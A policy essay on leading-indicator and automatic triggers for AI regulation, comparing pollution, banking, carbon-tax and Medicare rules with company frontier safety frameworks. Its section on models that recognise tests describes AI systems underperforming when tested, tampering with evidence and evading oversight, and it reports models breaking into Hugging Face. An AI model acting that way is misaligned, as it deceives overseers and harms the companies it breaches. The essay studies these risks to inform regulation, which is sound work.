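Delhi switched its automatic pollution rule from measurements to forecasts. Under the first version of its Graded Response Action Plan, which the Indian government adopted in January 2017, the emergency stage began only after fine particles had stayed above 300 micrograms per cubic metre, or coarser ones above 500, for 48 hours. People therefore breathed air this polluted for two days before the strictest measures could start.

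Since October 2022 the plan has used the city's air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air. Stage II applies above 300, Stage III above 400 and Stage IV above 450. The Commission for Air Quality Management, which runs the plan, was supposed to start each of these stages at least three days before the index was forecast to reach that level.

In November 2024 the commission still acted late. The index passed 400 on November 13, but Stage III, which stops most construction and keeps some older cars off the road, took effect on November 15. Stage IV, which keeps out most lorries, followed on November 18, when the index averaged 494. That day India's Supreme Court criticised the commission for waiting in the hope that the air would improve, and said it should have acted as soon as it expected the index to cross a threshold. The forecast trigger still left officials discretion,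 because they could hope that the next forecast would be better.

In December the court let the commission relax the restrictions but ordered it to start Stage III immediately if the index passed 350, and Stage IV if it passed 400. Delhi therefore had a forecast trigger and, as a backup, a measured trigger set 50 points below the old levels. In November 2025 the commission also moved several measures one stage earlier, including limits on how many staff could work in offices, which moved from Stage IV to Stage III.

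In 2025, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, found that the forecasts had predicted most days with an index above 300 but missed most days above 400, so they were least reliable for the days that called for the strictest measures. Forecasts of AI incidents could have the same weakness, since a forecast based on the trend in past counts would miss a model that breaks the trend. The effect of the restrictions is harder to judge because officials impose them in still weather and lift them when the wind returns, so the air would often have improved anyway.

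Construction workers lost wages whenever building stopped, and the Supreme Court ordered state governments to compensate them from a levy on building projects. An AI rule could also settle in advance who pays for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, a public fund might cover part of the cost for small companies.

### Calculating lead time

A leading indicator's *lead* is the time between the indicator reaching its trigger and harm, or a dangerous capability, reaching the level that lawmakers want to prevent. It has to cover everything that happens in between:

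time to spare = lead − (testing + decision + application)

If the result is negative, the requirements take effect too late, but even a short lead can reduce the harm. Suppose near misses in the running example rise two months before serious incidents do, and the regulator learns of both equally fast. Requirements would then take effect three months too late instead of five. With a four-month doubling time, incidents would reach 17 a month instead of 24, not counting the delay from averaging.

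For a capability trigger, the regulator creates the lead by placing the trigger below the dangerous level. Suppose agents become able to break into well-defended companies when their 50% time horizon reaches 32 hours, and that horizons double every four months. The regulator tests models every two months, so a model may cross the trigger up to two months before its next test. Running and checking the test takes another month, the next scheduled decision is up to a month away, and companies need three months to apply the requirements. In the worst case, the response takes seven months, or 1.75 doublings. The trigger should therefore be no higher than

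32 ÷ 2^1.75 = 9.5 hours

ErnestScribbler found that measured horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the measured horizon here could be too low by that much, the trigger has to fall to about 4 hours.

A fixed trigger gives less warning when progress speeds up. If horizons began doubling every two months, a trigger at 9.5 hours would give only 3.5 months of warning. In the worst case, the requirements would take effect 3.5 months late, when the horizon had reached about 108 hours. A rule could instead specify the warning time in months and require the regulator to recalculate the trigger whenever the estimated doubling time changes. Companies would then know how much notice to expect but not the exact score that would trigger the rule.

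A lower trigger is also more likely to tighten requirements for a capability that does no harm. This slows developers' releases and raises prices for their customers.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

Bank regulators have used a leading indicator since the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee created the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010 so that banks would build up extra capital while credit was booming and could use it when losses came. Its guide for setting the buffer starts with the *credit-to-GDP gap*:

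gap = (credit to households and businesses ÷ GDP) × 100 − long-run trend

A statistical method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter draws the trend. It chooses the line that minimises, summed over all quarters,

(ratio − trend)² + 400,000 × (change in the trend's slope)²

The large number makes bends in the trend costly, so it moves slowly. National authorities recalculate it each quarter from past data only.

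The buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $1.25 billion more capital. The formula is only a starting point, because national authorities make the decision and may depart from it.

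Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. The committee allowed for this delay when it chose the lower mark. It wanted the gap to pass 2 points at least two to three years before a crisis, so that banks would have time to raise the capital.

The gap is difficult to measure during a boom. In a 2011 paper, Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl compared real-time estimates of the US gap with later ones and found that the revisions were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend, whose latest values change as new quarters of data are added. Corrections to the credit and GDP data contributed relatively little. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated that acting on a mistaken estimate could wrongly cut a large volume of lending, though it would raise loan rates only modestly. Much of the harm would fall on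 prospective borrowers who had not contributed to any boom.

Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, answered in 2014 that these revisions do not matter much for an early warning. A regulator needs a real-time figure that tends to rise before crises, and the real-time gap has done so in many countries, even if later data change the estimate of the trend. An indicator can predict well without being an accurate measurement. This is a good argument for using the gap as an alarm, but a weaker one for using a formula that converts each point of the gap into an exact amount of capital.

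The gap can also stay below zero for years after a boom and a crash, because the trend still reflects the boom, and this keeps the formula's buffer at zero. The Bank of England therefore set its buffer largely by judgement. In December 2019 it announced an increase from 1% to 2%, to take effect a year later, but when the pandemic struck it cut the buffer to zero in March 2020. Even the existing 1% was more than most countries had. No credit boom had preceded the pandemic, and many authorities had no buffer to release.

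Many authorities now require a buffer in normal times, without waiting for a signal. By 2024 Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had set theirs at 2%, Ireland at 1.5% and Australia at 1%. This protects banks against shocks that no credit indicator predicts, and authorities no longer depend on spotting a boom a year or more in advance. Banks bear the cost of the extra capital in quiet years and may pass some of it on to borrowers.

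### Starting strict

An AI regulator could likewise require outside testing and limited access from the start, but the condition for loosening them would have to be different. Authorities release a bank buffer in times of trouble to absorb losses, but safety tests are most valuable when problems appear. An AI regulator should therefore relax the tests only after there is evidence that they are no longer needed.

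Collecting that evidence can take a long time. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a serious incident, and incidents are independent, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Agents in the running example cause 4 serious incidents per million tasks. To show that a new agent causes fewer than 2, a developer would need 1.5 million tasks with no serious incident. That would take 15 months if the strict rules limit the agent to 100,000 tasks a month. In that time, capabilities that double every four months would grow more than thirteenfold, and few customers might still want the agent.

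A good agent could also fail. If its true rate is 1 incident per million tasks, half the permitted level, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million tasks without an incident. The regulator could widen access in stages, so that evidence accumulates faster as confidence grows, or count near misses and blocked actions as evidence too. Otherwise the strict default could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Officials have little reason to hurry, since the public will blame them for an accident after they loosen the rules but seldom for delaying a useful product.

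Strict defaults suit harms that are irreversible or very large, because mistakenly delaying a release then does much less damage than mistakenly allowing one. For ordinary harms, the burden on users can easily outweigh the benefit.

### Choosing capability tripwires

If-then commitments are leading-indicator rules, so their value depends on which capabilities they watch. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

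1. There is a plausible way for a model with the capability to harm society if its developer released it widely without protections.
2. Protections that reduce the risk to a low level could be hard to put in place.
3. Without them, there is a realistic chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
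5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second criterion is partly about lead time. If a company can fix a problem quickly and cheaply, it can do so as soon as the risk seems plausible. Tripwires are for protections that take a long time to prepare, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights.

The damage criterion accounts for how people would respond. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. Early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection before losses became enormous, so fraud may not need a tripwire. A rule based on incident counts could handle harms like this, where early cases are small and people can learn from them. Capability triggers are for harms whose first case may already be intolerable.

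Six candidate tripwires at least plausibly met the criteria. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others concern cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky offered them as a sketch, without firm conclusions. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The case for the cyber tripwires seemed weaker than for some of the others, partly because past cyberattacks had done limited damage. NotPetya, among the costliest, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. Less than two years after Karnofsky's sketch, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity.

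Each tripwire comes with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that someone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, the test might be whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Tests that are easier to run can cover skills that a model would need to pass the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could settle whether it has the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that it does.

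*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes moving the triggers to "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies would define these skills so that every company measured the same things. Their definitions would replace phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable observers can interpret differently. Precursors also give some warning, but nobody will know how much until they have seen how quickly models go from the component skills to the dangerous one.

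### Warning signs for AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed proposal for an early warning covers AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, sets the dangerous level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more capability from the same computing power. A company that used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months would then halve it every 4 months.

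A company should pause development at either of two warning signs unless it has strong protections. One is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The other is AI that can do many research tasks by itself, enough that a threefold speed-up might soon follow. To test for the second sign, developers could, for example, choose ten research tasks such that a model that can do fewer than five could not plausibly speed up progress that much.

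Looking back over 18 months avoids reacting to a lucky spell, but it uses up most of the warning time. Suppose the pace climbs steadily over two years from normal to the danger level of three times normal. It reaches twice normal after 12 months, but the 18-month average does not until month 21, three months before the danger level. Forethought wants measurements every two months, so the warning could come with only a month to spare. When AI is very likely the cause, the note allows a shorter test of one year's progress in six months. That test would give a warning in month 15, nine months before the danger level.

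If the pace jumped directly from normal to threefold, the 18-month test would respond nine months later and the six-month test three months later. Forethought includes the second sign, based on research tasks, because the first fails when acceleration is sudden. The second sign produces more false alarms, since a model may do well on ten set tasks and still add little to real research. The note suggests that when this sign appears, a company could pause, give a few employees access to the model, and measure how much it helps them in a randomised trial.

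### Early warnings in company frameworks

Companies have added early warnings below the capability levels they consider dangerous, and these leave different amounts of room for judgement. Google has the most explicit rule on lead time. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" for each critical capability level, designed to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

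In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked capability levels", which carry milder protections against significant harms that could occur below the critical level. But one of its critical levels for AI research still applies only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. That makes it a lagging indicator, although its alert threshold can give earlier notice.

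Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress as soon as the company observes *or expects* it, provided the doubling plausibly results largely from automated research. The policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections, but it does not yet define them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) starts with leading indicators of high-risk capabilities and follows with a deeper assessment.

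OpenAI's High level is an early warning for its Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development of a Critical one. Its self-improvement threshold can alternatively be met through a lagging indicator, but when OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, it acted on weaker evidence than the framework's definition of Critical requires. It had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

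The pause mattered because the new protections took time to build. On August 18, eleven days after announcing the pause, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. Because the work had stopped, the delay held up the company's own projects instead of leaving outsiders exposed to the risk. A regulator could likewise require companies to suspend activity involving the most dangerous capabilities from the day of the trigger until the safeguards are ready.

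The burden on OpenAI was considerable. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring used additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. The Hugging Face breach contributed to these decisions, so acting early on Astra does not account for the whole burden. If later tests had not confirmed the Critical rating, the time would have been lost to a false alarm.

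### When tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic's experience shows how testing can take up the advance warning a trigger is meant to give. The company had expected its capability thresholds to create agreement about risk, but Anthropic (2026) reports that they were much more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

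If a study takes eight months and capabilities double every four, the latest model may be four times as capable as the one studied by the time the results come in. Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. This works when safeguards are affordable, as these were. The company found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments or competitors to act, and a binding rule would face the same objection. The rule should therefore specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, for instance that protections apply until the developer provides evidence that the model lacks the capability.

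Tests also become too easy as models improve. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described how METR spent months designing research tasks that would take skilled people eight hours. Models did roughly as well as people did in their first two hours. A developer can reassure a regulator by showing that a model fails a test, but only while people can still write tests it fails.

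The opposite problem is a test that understates what a model can do because the testers fail to get its best performance. Google warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous capability than it does in its own tests. It tries to allow for this by testing models with extra tools and computing power. It worries less about underestimating a model's ability to do AI research, because it doubts that outsiders would try much harder than Google to draw out that ability.

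Vague definitions leave room for dispute even after a dramatic event. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some experts thought the models had already shown Critical capability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that "OpenAI needs to say much more" (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The article also included the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI kept its existing models at High. Its definition of Critical requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and people can argue about what counts as "many" or "hardened". A rule could avoid part of this argument by listing real events, such as an unauthorised break-in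 at another company, that trigger the stricter requirements regardless of test scores.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently, a good safety result is weaker evidence of safety. A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the model held back, though a high score is still informative because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. Capability triggers depend heavily on low scores, which allow a company to continue without further protections.

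Anthropic declines to guarantee some of its safety goals because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, reviewers should consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence. Google tracks a level of "stealth and situational awareness" at which a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A regulator could use a similar level to decide when low test scores are no longer enough evidence of safety.

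Another response is to measure something more basic than behaviour in a test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure it early in training, before a model has learned to work as an agent. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and gain further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what those capabilities will be. Under this proposal, companies would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

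A perplexity limit would give early warning but would be only loosely connected to any particular harm. It would also need a common scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 words. One divides them into 1,300 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.9, and the other into 1,950 tokens with an average of 0.6. Both total 1,170, so the models predict the text equally well, although the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of words or characters makes the scores comparable, provided that the companies use the same text and none of them has trained on it.

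### New uses of old models

A capability trigger normally applies when a developer builds or changes a model, but harm can also increase when people give an old model new tools, connect it to sensitive systems or think of a new way to misuse it. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully new or better capabilities that could undermine the earlier safety case. A customer giving an unchanged model access to a hospital's records would not meet this condition, though Google also monitors its models after release and can update its safeguards.

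Developers can misjudge new uses inside their own companies too. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Painter suggests that, as capability tests become less informative, companies may need triggers based on how much people use AI or on incident reports. Measures of use can still give some warning. For example, a regulator could require a new review when the number of agents with access to payment systems doubles, even if the underlying model has not changed. Incident reports reintroduce the delays in discovery and reporting, but they can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. A capability trigger therefore needs an incident count as a backup, much as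 Delhi's forecasts needed a measured threshold.

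## Keeping the rule from being gamed or suspended

A company that faces stricter requirements at 10 incidents a month can make its agents safer, or it can find ways to lower the count without making them safer. If the average reaches 10 anyway, the industry can ask officials or legislators to suspend the rule. In other fields with automatic rules, people have manipulated the measurements and asked for rules to be suspended, and some designs have resisted these efforts better than others.

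### Lowering the count without lowering the harm

Companies have four main ways to respond to the indicator instead of the harm, and each leaves traces that a regulator can look for.

| Response | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting less | A company stops searching its logs for incidents | Auditors find that companies report a smaller share of incidents, while victims and journalists find as many as before |
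| Reclassifying events | A company files a serious incident as a near miss | Near misses rise by about as much as serious incidents fall |
| Staying just under the threshold | A developer stops training a model at a time horizon of 9.4 hours when the trigger is 9.5 | Many results fall just below the limit and few just above it |
| Rushing releases | Developers release agents before approval becomes compulsory | Releases rise before a tightening and drop sharply after it |

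Most of these signs can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose companies used to record 10 serious incidents and 30 near misses a month, and now record 6 and 34. Better safeguards may have stopped four incidents in time, or companies may have started grading events more leniently. The regulator could check by having outside reviewers regrade a random sample of near-miss reports without seeing the companies' grades. If reviewers used to rate one near miss in thirty as serious and now rate one in seven that way, companies have probably been grading events more leniently.

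Clustering just below a limit shows that people are responding to it, but the response may still do some good. England set hospitals a target of treating, admitting or discharging emergency patients within four hours, and a noticeably large number of patients left the emergency department just before the deadline. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and cut their mortality by about 14%.

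Polluters have also behaved better when someone was measuring. Some US air monitors run only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data and found that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. If an AI regulator audits logs every January, companies could likewise behave better that month, so the regulator should choose its audit dates at random.

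Rushed releases are hardest to prevent when new requirements don't apply to existing products. The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act will cover most systems already on the market only if developers later change the design significantly, which gives them a reason to release early. Companies in the EU carbon market likewise changed their behaviour before the rule changed.

### A simulation of firms that learn the rule

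An automatic rule has to be precise enough to calculate, but that precision also helps companies learn exactly what they can get away with. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) studied this problem by simulating 80 firms over 240 periods under a legal limit on risk. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn which strategies bring the most profit after compliance costs and penalties, and copy successful competitors.

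The simulation runs each of five kinds of regulation 30 times, using the same random numbers for each kind. The table shows results from the last 30% of each run. The harm scale has no real-world unit.

| Regulation | Harm | Firms just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.175 | 36.7% |
| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.202 | 41.1% |
| Machine-readable rule, ordinary updating | 0.194 | 40.9% |
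| Machine-readable rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.183 | 38.2% |
| Machine-readable rule, updating with random audits and an outcome check | 0.177 | 38.0% |

Under ordinary updating, the regulator changed the limit and the audit rate when harm rose or more firms clustered at the limit. This reduced harm by about 4% but had no reliable effect on clustering, because firms moved to the new limit. A regulator that learned by trial and error did better on both measures, but it changed its rules about thirteen times as much, which would make planning difficult for real companies.

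The last regime added two safeguards. The regulator randomly varied the margin it used when choosing firms to audit, and it could intervene when a rough, partly delayed measure of harm was high, even if the firm was within the legal limit. The expected number of audits stayed the same, but harm was 12% lower than under the machine-readable rule that never changed.

The outcome check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm. In a further test with 12 runs of each version, harm was 0.177 with both safeguards, 0.179 without the random margin and 0.197 without the outcome check. Raising the audit rate by a third instead of adding either safeguard left harm at 0.196. However, the regulator intervened in 9.8% of cases with both safeguards, compared with 4.1% under the fixed rule. A real regulator would need staff for those interventions even if its audit budget did not change. Firms still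 chose strategies at the edge of the law about 80% of the time, down from 87%.

All the data are synthetic. He chose how much profit and harm each strategy would bring, and the model has no courts or lobbyists. Some of the extra harm under machine-readable rules comes from assumptions that such rules let firms adjust faster, copy one another more and do more damage through loopholes. When only the precision of the enforcement signal changed, harm was 0.179. The results show that gaming can arise from plausible assumptions, but they can't be used to predict how much gaming AI companies would do.

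An outcome check also needs a measure of harm that companies don't control. The regulator in the running example could compare company reports with insurance claims and hospital records. These records often arrive late, so the check would catch persistent gaming more easily than a sudden change.

### Counting the industry or each company

An industry-wide count makes careful companies pay for careless ones. Suppose twenty companies of equal size share the $12 million monthly cost of strict requirements in the running example. When the average reaches 10, a company with no incidents pays $600,000 a month, the same as the company that caused most of the incidents. A company that improves its safeguards pays for them itself but shares the benefit with the other nineteen.

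Counting each company separately would fix this, but each company has too few incidents for its count to be reliable. Four incidents a month across twenty companies is 2.4 per company per year. The threshold of 10 is two and a half times the current monthly total for the industry, so the equivalent for one company is 6 a year. If incidents are independent, a company whose risk has not changed reaches 6 by chance in about 3.6% of years. With twenty companies, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is roughly even. A company whose risk has risen to 6 a year has a 45% chance of staying below the threshold that year. Both errors would be more likely if incidents were clustered.

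A regulator can combine the two counts. The industry-wide average would decide *when* requirements tighten, and each company's own record would decide *how much* they tighten for that company. Insurers have long faced the same problem when setting premiums for employers with few accidents, and they combine each employer's record with the average for its industry. One version of the calculation is

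relative risk = (company's incidents + 4) ÷ (expected incidents + 4)

where expected incidents are the number that an average company with the same amount of use would cause. The 4 assumes that companies' true rates typically differ from the average by half. If they differ less, the number should be larger, which gives less weight to the company's own record.

| Company | Expected incidents in a year | Actual incidents | Relative risk |
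|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no incidents | 2.4 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Small, many incidents | 2.4 | 6 | 1.56 |
| Large, many incidents | 24 | 60 | 2.29 |

Both companies with many incidents had two and a half times the expected number, but the larger company's record is much stronger evidence. If the regulator scaled testing and audits so that their cost followed relative risk, the small company with no incidents would pay about $375,000 a month and the other small company about $940,000. Each extra incident would add about $94,000 a month to a small company's own bill while the strict requirements lasted, compared with only $33,000 under the sliding scale described earlier, with costs shared equally.

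The drawback is that a company also gains more by hiding an incident. The regulator would have to audit individual companies more closely than it would for an industry-wide count. It could base part of the score on those audits and on near misses, which are more common than incidents. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, are serious enough that a single case should tighten requirements for the company responsible.

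Another design lets a company opt out of the collective rule by meeting a stricter individual standard. For instance, a company that passed an independent security test every quarter could avoid the extra audits when the industry's count rose. The test would have to be hard, or the riskiest companies would opt out too.

### The Swiss carbon levy

Since 2008, Switzerland has charged a levy on carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and other fuels used mainly for heat. The government set emissions targets in advance, as percentages of 1990 levels, along with the higher rates that would apply if the country missed them.

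| Year measured | Emissions had to exceed this share of 1990 level | New rate per tonne | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 94% | 12 francs | January 2008 |
| 2008 | 86.5% | 36 francs | January 2010 |
| 2012 | 79% | 60 francs | January 2014 |
| 2014 | 78% | 84 francs | January 2016 |
| 2016 | 73% | 96 francs | January 2018 |
| 2020 | 67% | 120 francs | January 2022 |

For 2014 and 2016, the size of the increase depended on how far emissions missed the target. Emissions between 76% and 78% of the 1990 level in 2014 would have raised the rate to 72 francs instead of 84, and emissions above 76% in 2016 would have raised it to 120 francs instead of 96.

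Each increase started one year after the end of the year measured, or about 18 months after its midpoint. That delay would be long for a fast-growing harm, but heating emissions change slowly, as people replace boilers and insulate buildings. The delay also gave households time to prepare for the higher price.

The last increase shows the value of settling the response in advance. On June 13, 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a new climate law that would have raised the levy's maximum from 120 francs to 210. The following month, the government announced that heating emissions in 2020 had been 31% below the 1990 level, missing the 33% target. The levy therefore rose to 120 francs in January 2022 under the old law, even though voters had rejected a stricter one. That was the legal maximum, so it could not rise further. A rule's highest step needs as much care as its first, because missing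 a target after reaching it has no automatic consequence.

### Medicare's payment formula

In 1997 the US Congress created an automatic rule to control how much Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, spent on doctors. The rule, called the *sustainable growth rate* formula, set a target for total spending based partly on economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, the formula cut the fee for every service the next year.

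Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Congress blocked the next cut, in 2003, and kept blocking later ones, passing 17 overrides by the spring of 2014. In April 2015, with a 21% cut due, it repealed the formula.

The cuts grew because Congress postponed them without resetting the formula. From 2007 it usually specified that the next year's fees be calculated as if the latest override had never happened. If a rule requires a 5% cut every year and legislators postpone each one in this way, the cut due after five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Hardly anyone would let a cut that large happen, though the first year's 5% cut was merely unpopular.

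The formula also had the collective problem, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income immediately, while any benefit from lower total spending was spread across all the doctors in the programme. Individual doctors could do little to avoid the cuts, but they could lobby against them together.

### Why one rule survived and the other did not

Both rules would take effect if legislators did nothing, so this does not explain the difference. The size of the steps probably mattered more. The last Swiss increase, of 24 francs a tonne, added about 6 centimes to the price of a litre of heating oil. Congress faced a cut of more than a fifth in doctors' fees, along with warnings that doctors would stop seeing Medicare patients.

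A household could also reduce what it paid under the Swiss levy by using less oil, whatever its neighbours did. The government returned about two-thirds of the revenue to residents and companies, and energy-intensive companies could avoid the levy by committing to their own targets. Finally, a missed target led to one fixed increase, whereas overridden Medicare cuts accumulated.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences was decisive, and the countries' political systems differ too. But the comparison raises a difficulty for AI. When incidents double every four months, small steps cannot keep up and a single large restriction works better, but large restrictions are also the most likely to provoke an override. The best time to adopt a strong rule is therefore while harm is low, because companies then have months to prepare for a restriction they know is coming.

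A rule based on an incident average at least avoids the accumulation that ruined the Medicare formula, as long as it has only one step. If officials suspend that step for two months, the requirements due afterwards are no stricter than the ones they suspended. A rule that adds a step every month would need a provision to keep suspended steps from accumulating.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

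A company that writes its own rule can also write its own exceptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* permits the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
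- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, restricting OpenAI's model prevents less harm but still burdens its legitimate users. The third condition also limits how far standards could fall. If every company adopted the clause, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use it, and the others would have to keep their safeguards stronger than that company's.

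But that level could be very low, and the least careful company would set it. The first condition offers less protection than it seems to, because small increases in risk add up. Suppose five companies weaken their safeguards, and each adds 10% to the risk that the careless release created. Each could plausibly call its own contribution minor, but together they add 50%. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it meets the conditions.

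A binding rule for all developers would remove most of the reason for such a clause. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for combining collective action among leading developers with government measures to slow development when safety requires it.

OpenAI did act on its own threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the Astra pause as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. But most of the framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI announced its rewrite only after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model reached that level.

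The new framework may turn out stricter, but a threshold offers limited assurance if the company can redefine it once a model reaches it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days. However, OpenAI complies with that law through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework, where the competitor clause appears. The duty to justify changes may therefore not cover that clause.

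### Europe's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU considered a different kind of trigger for its rules on high-risk AI and then replaced it with fixed dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules should start only after it had confirmed that technical standards and other help with compliance were available. The rules would have applied six months after that decision to systems used in areas such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI in regulized products such as medical devices. If no decision came in time, they would have started anyway, on December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

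The final law keeps those two dates and drops the trigger. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists them as the dates when the two sets of rules will apply. The change removed a small chance of an earlier start. For the first group's rules to start early, the Commission would have had to decide before June 2027, but the standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems.

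Tying the trigger to technical standards also creates an incentive to delay. Companies' experts help write those standards, so some of the people who would have to comply could influence when the obligation began. The backstop dates limited how much anyone could gain by delaying. Fixed dates remove the incentive and let companies plan.

But legislators can move a fixed date too. The first group's rules were originally due on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), published on July 24, postponed them by sixteen months, nine days before they would have applied. The delay left companies that had waited better off than those that had already spent money preparing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That criticism applies to any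 suspension that doesn't address the problem that prompted it.

### Commitment and discretion

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) makes the classic argument for commitment, which is that officials who decide afresh each time can do worse than officials bound by a rule, even if each decision looks sensible when they make it. For example, a regulator might announce strict testing from next year so that companies will hire testers now. If few companies do, enforcing the requirement will take many products off the market, and the regulator will be tempted to postpone it. Companies that foresee this have little reason to hire testers. If officials cannot easily suspend the rule, preparing for it is worthwhile.

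The argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every way AI might cause harm. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to other complex systems, in which small changes can have large effects and one failure can set off others. Highly detailed rules that try to anticipate every contingency work poorly in such systems. They note that the EU's AI Act does not specify what information would lead officials to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. They argue that this need not be a defect, because open-ended standards, which let officials decide what evidence justifies action, may on balance be better than more prescriptive ones.

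The simulation by He gives this view some support, since the vague rule produced slightly less harm than even the best machine-readable one. Vagueness makes it harder for companies to find the limit, but it also makes it harder for honest companies to know what to do. The simulation captures this second effect less well.

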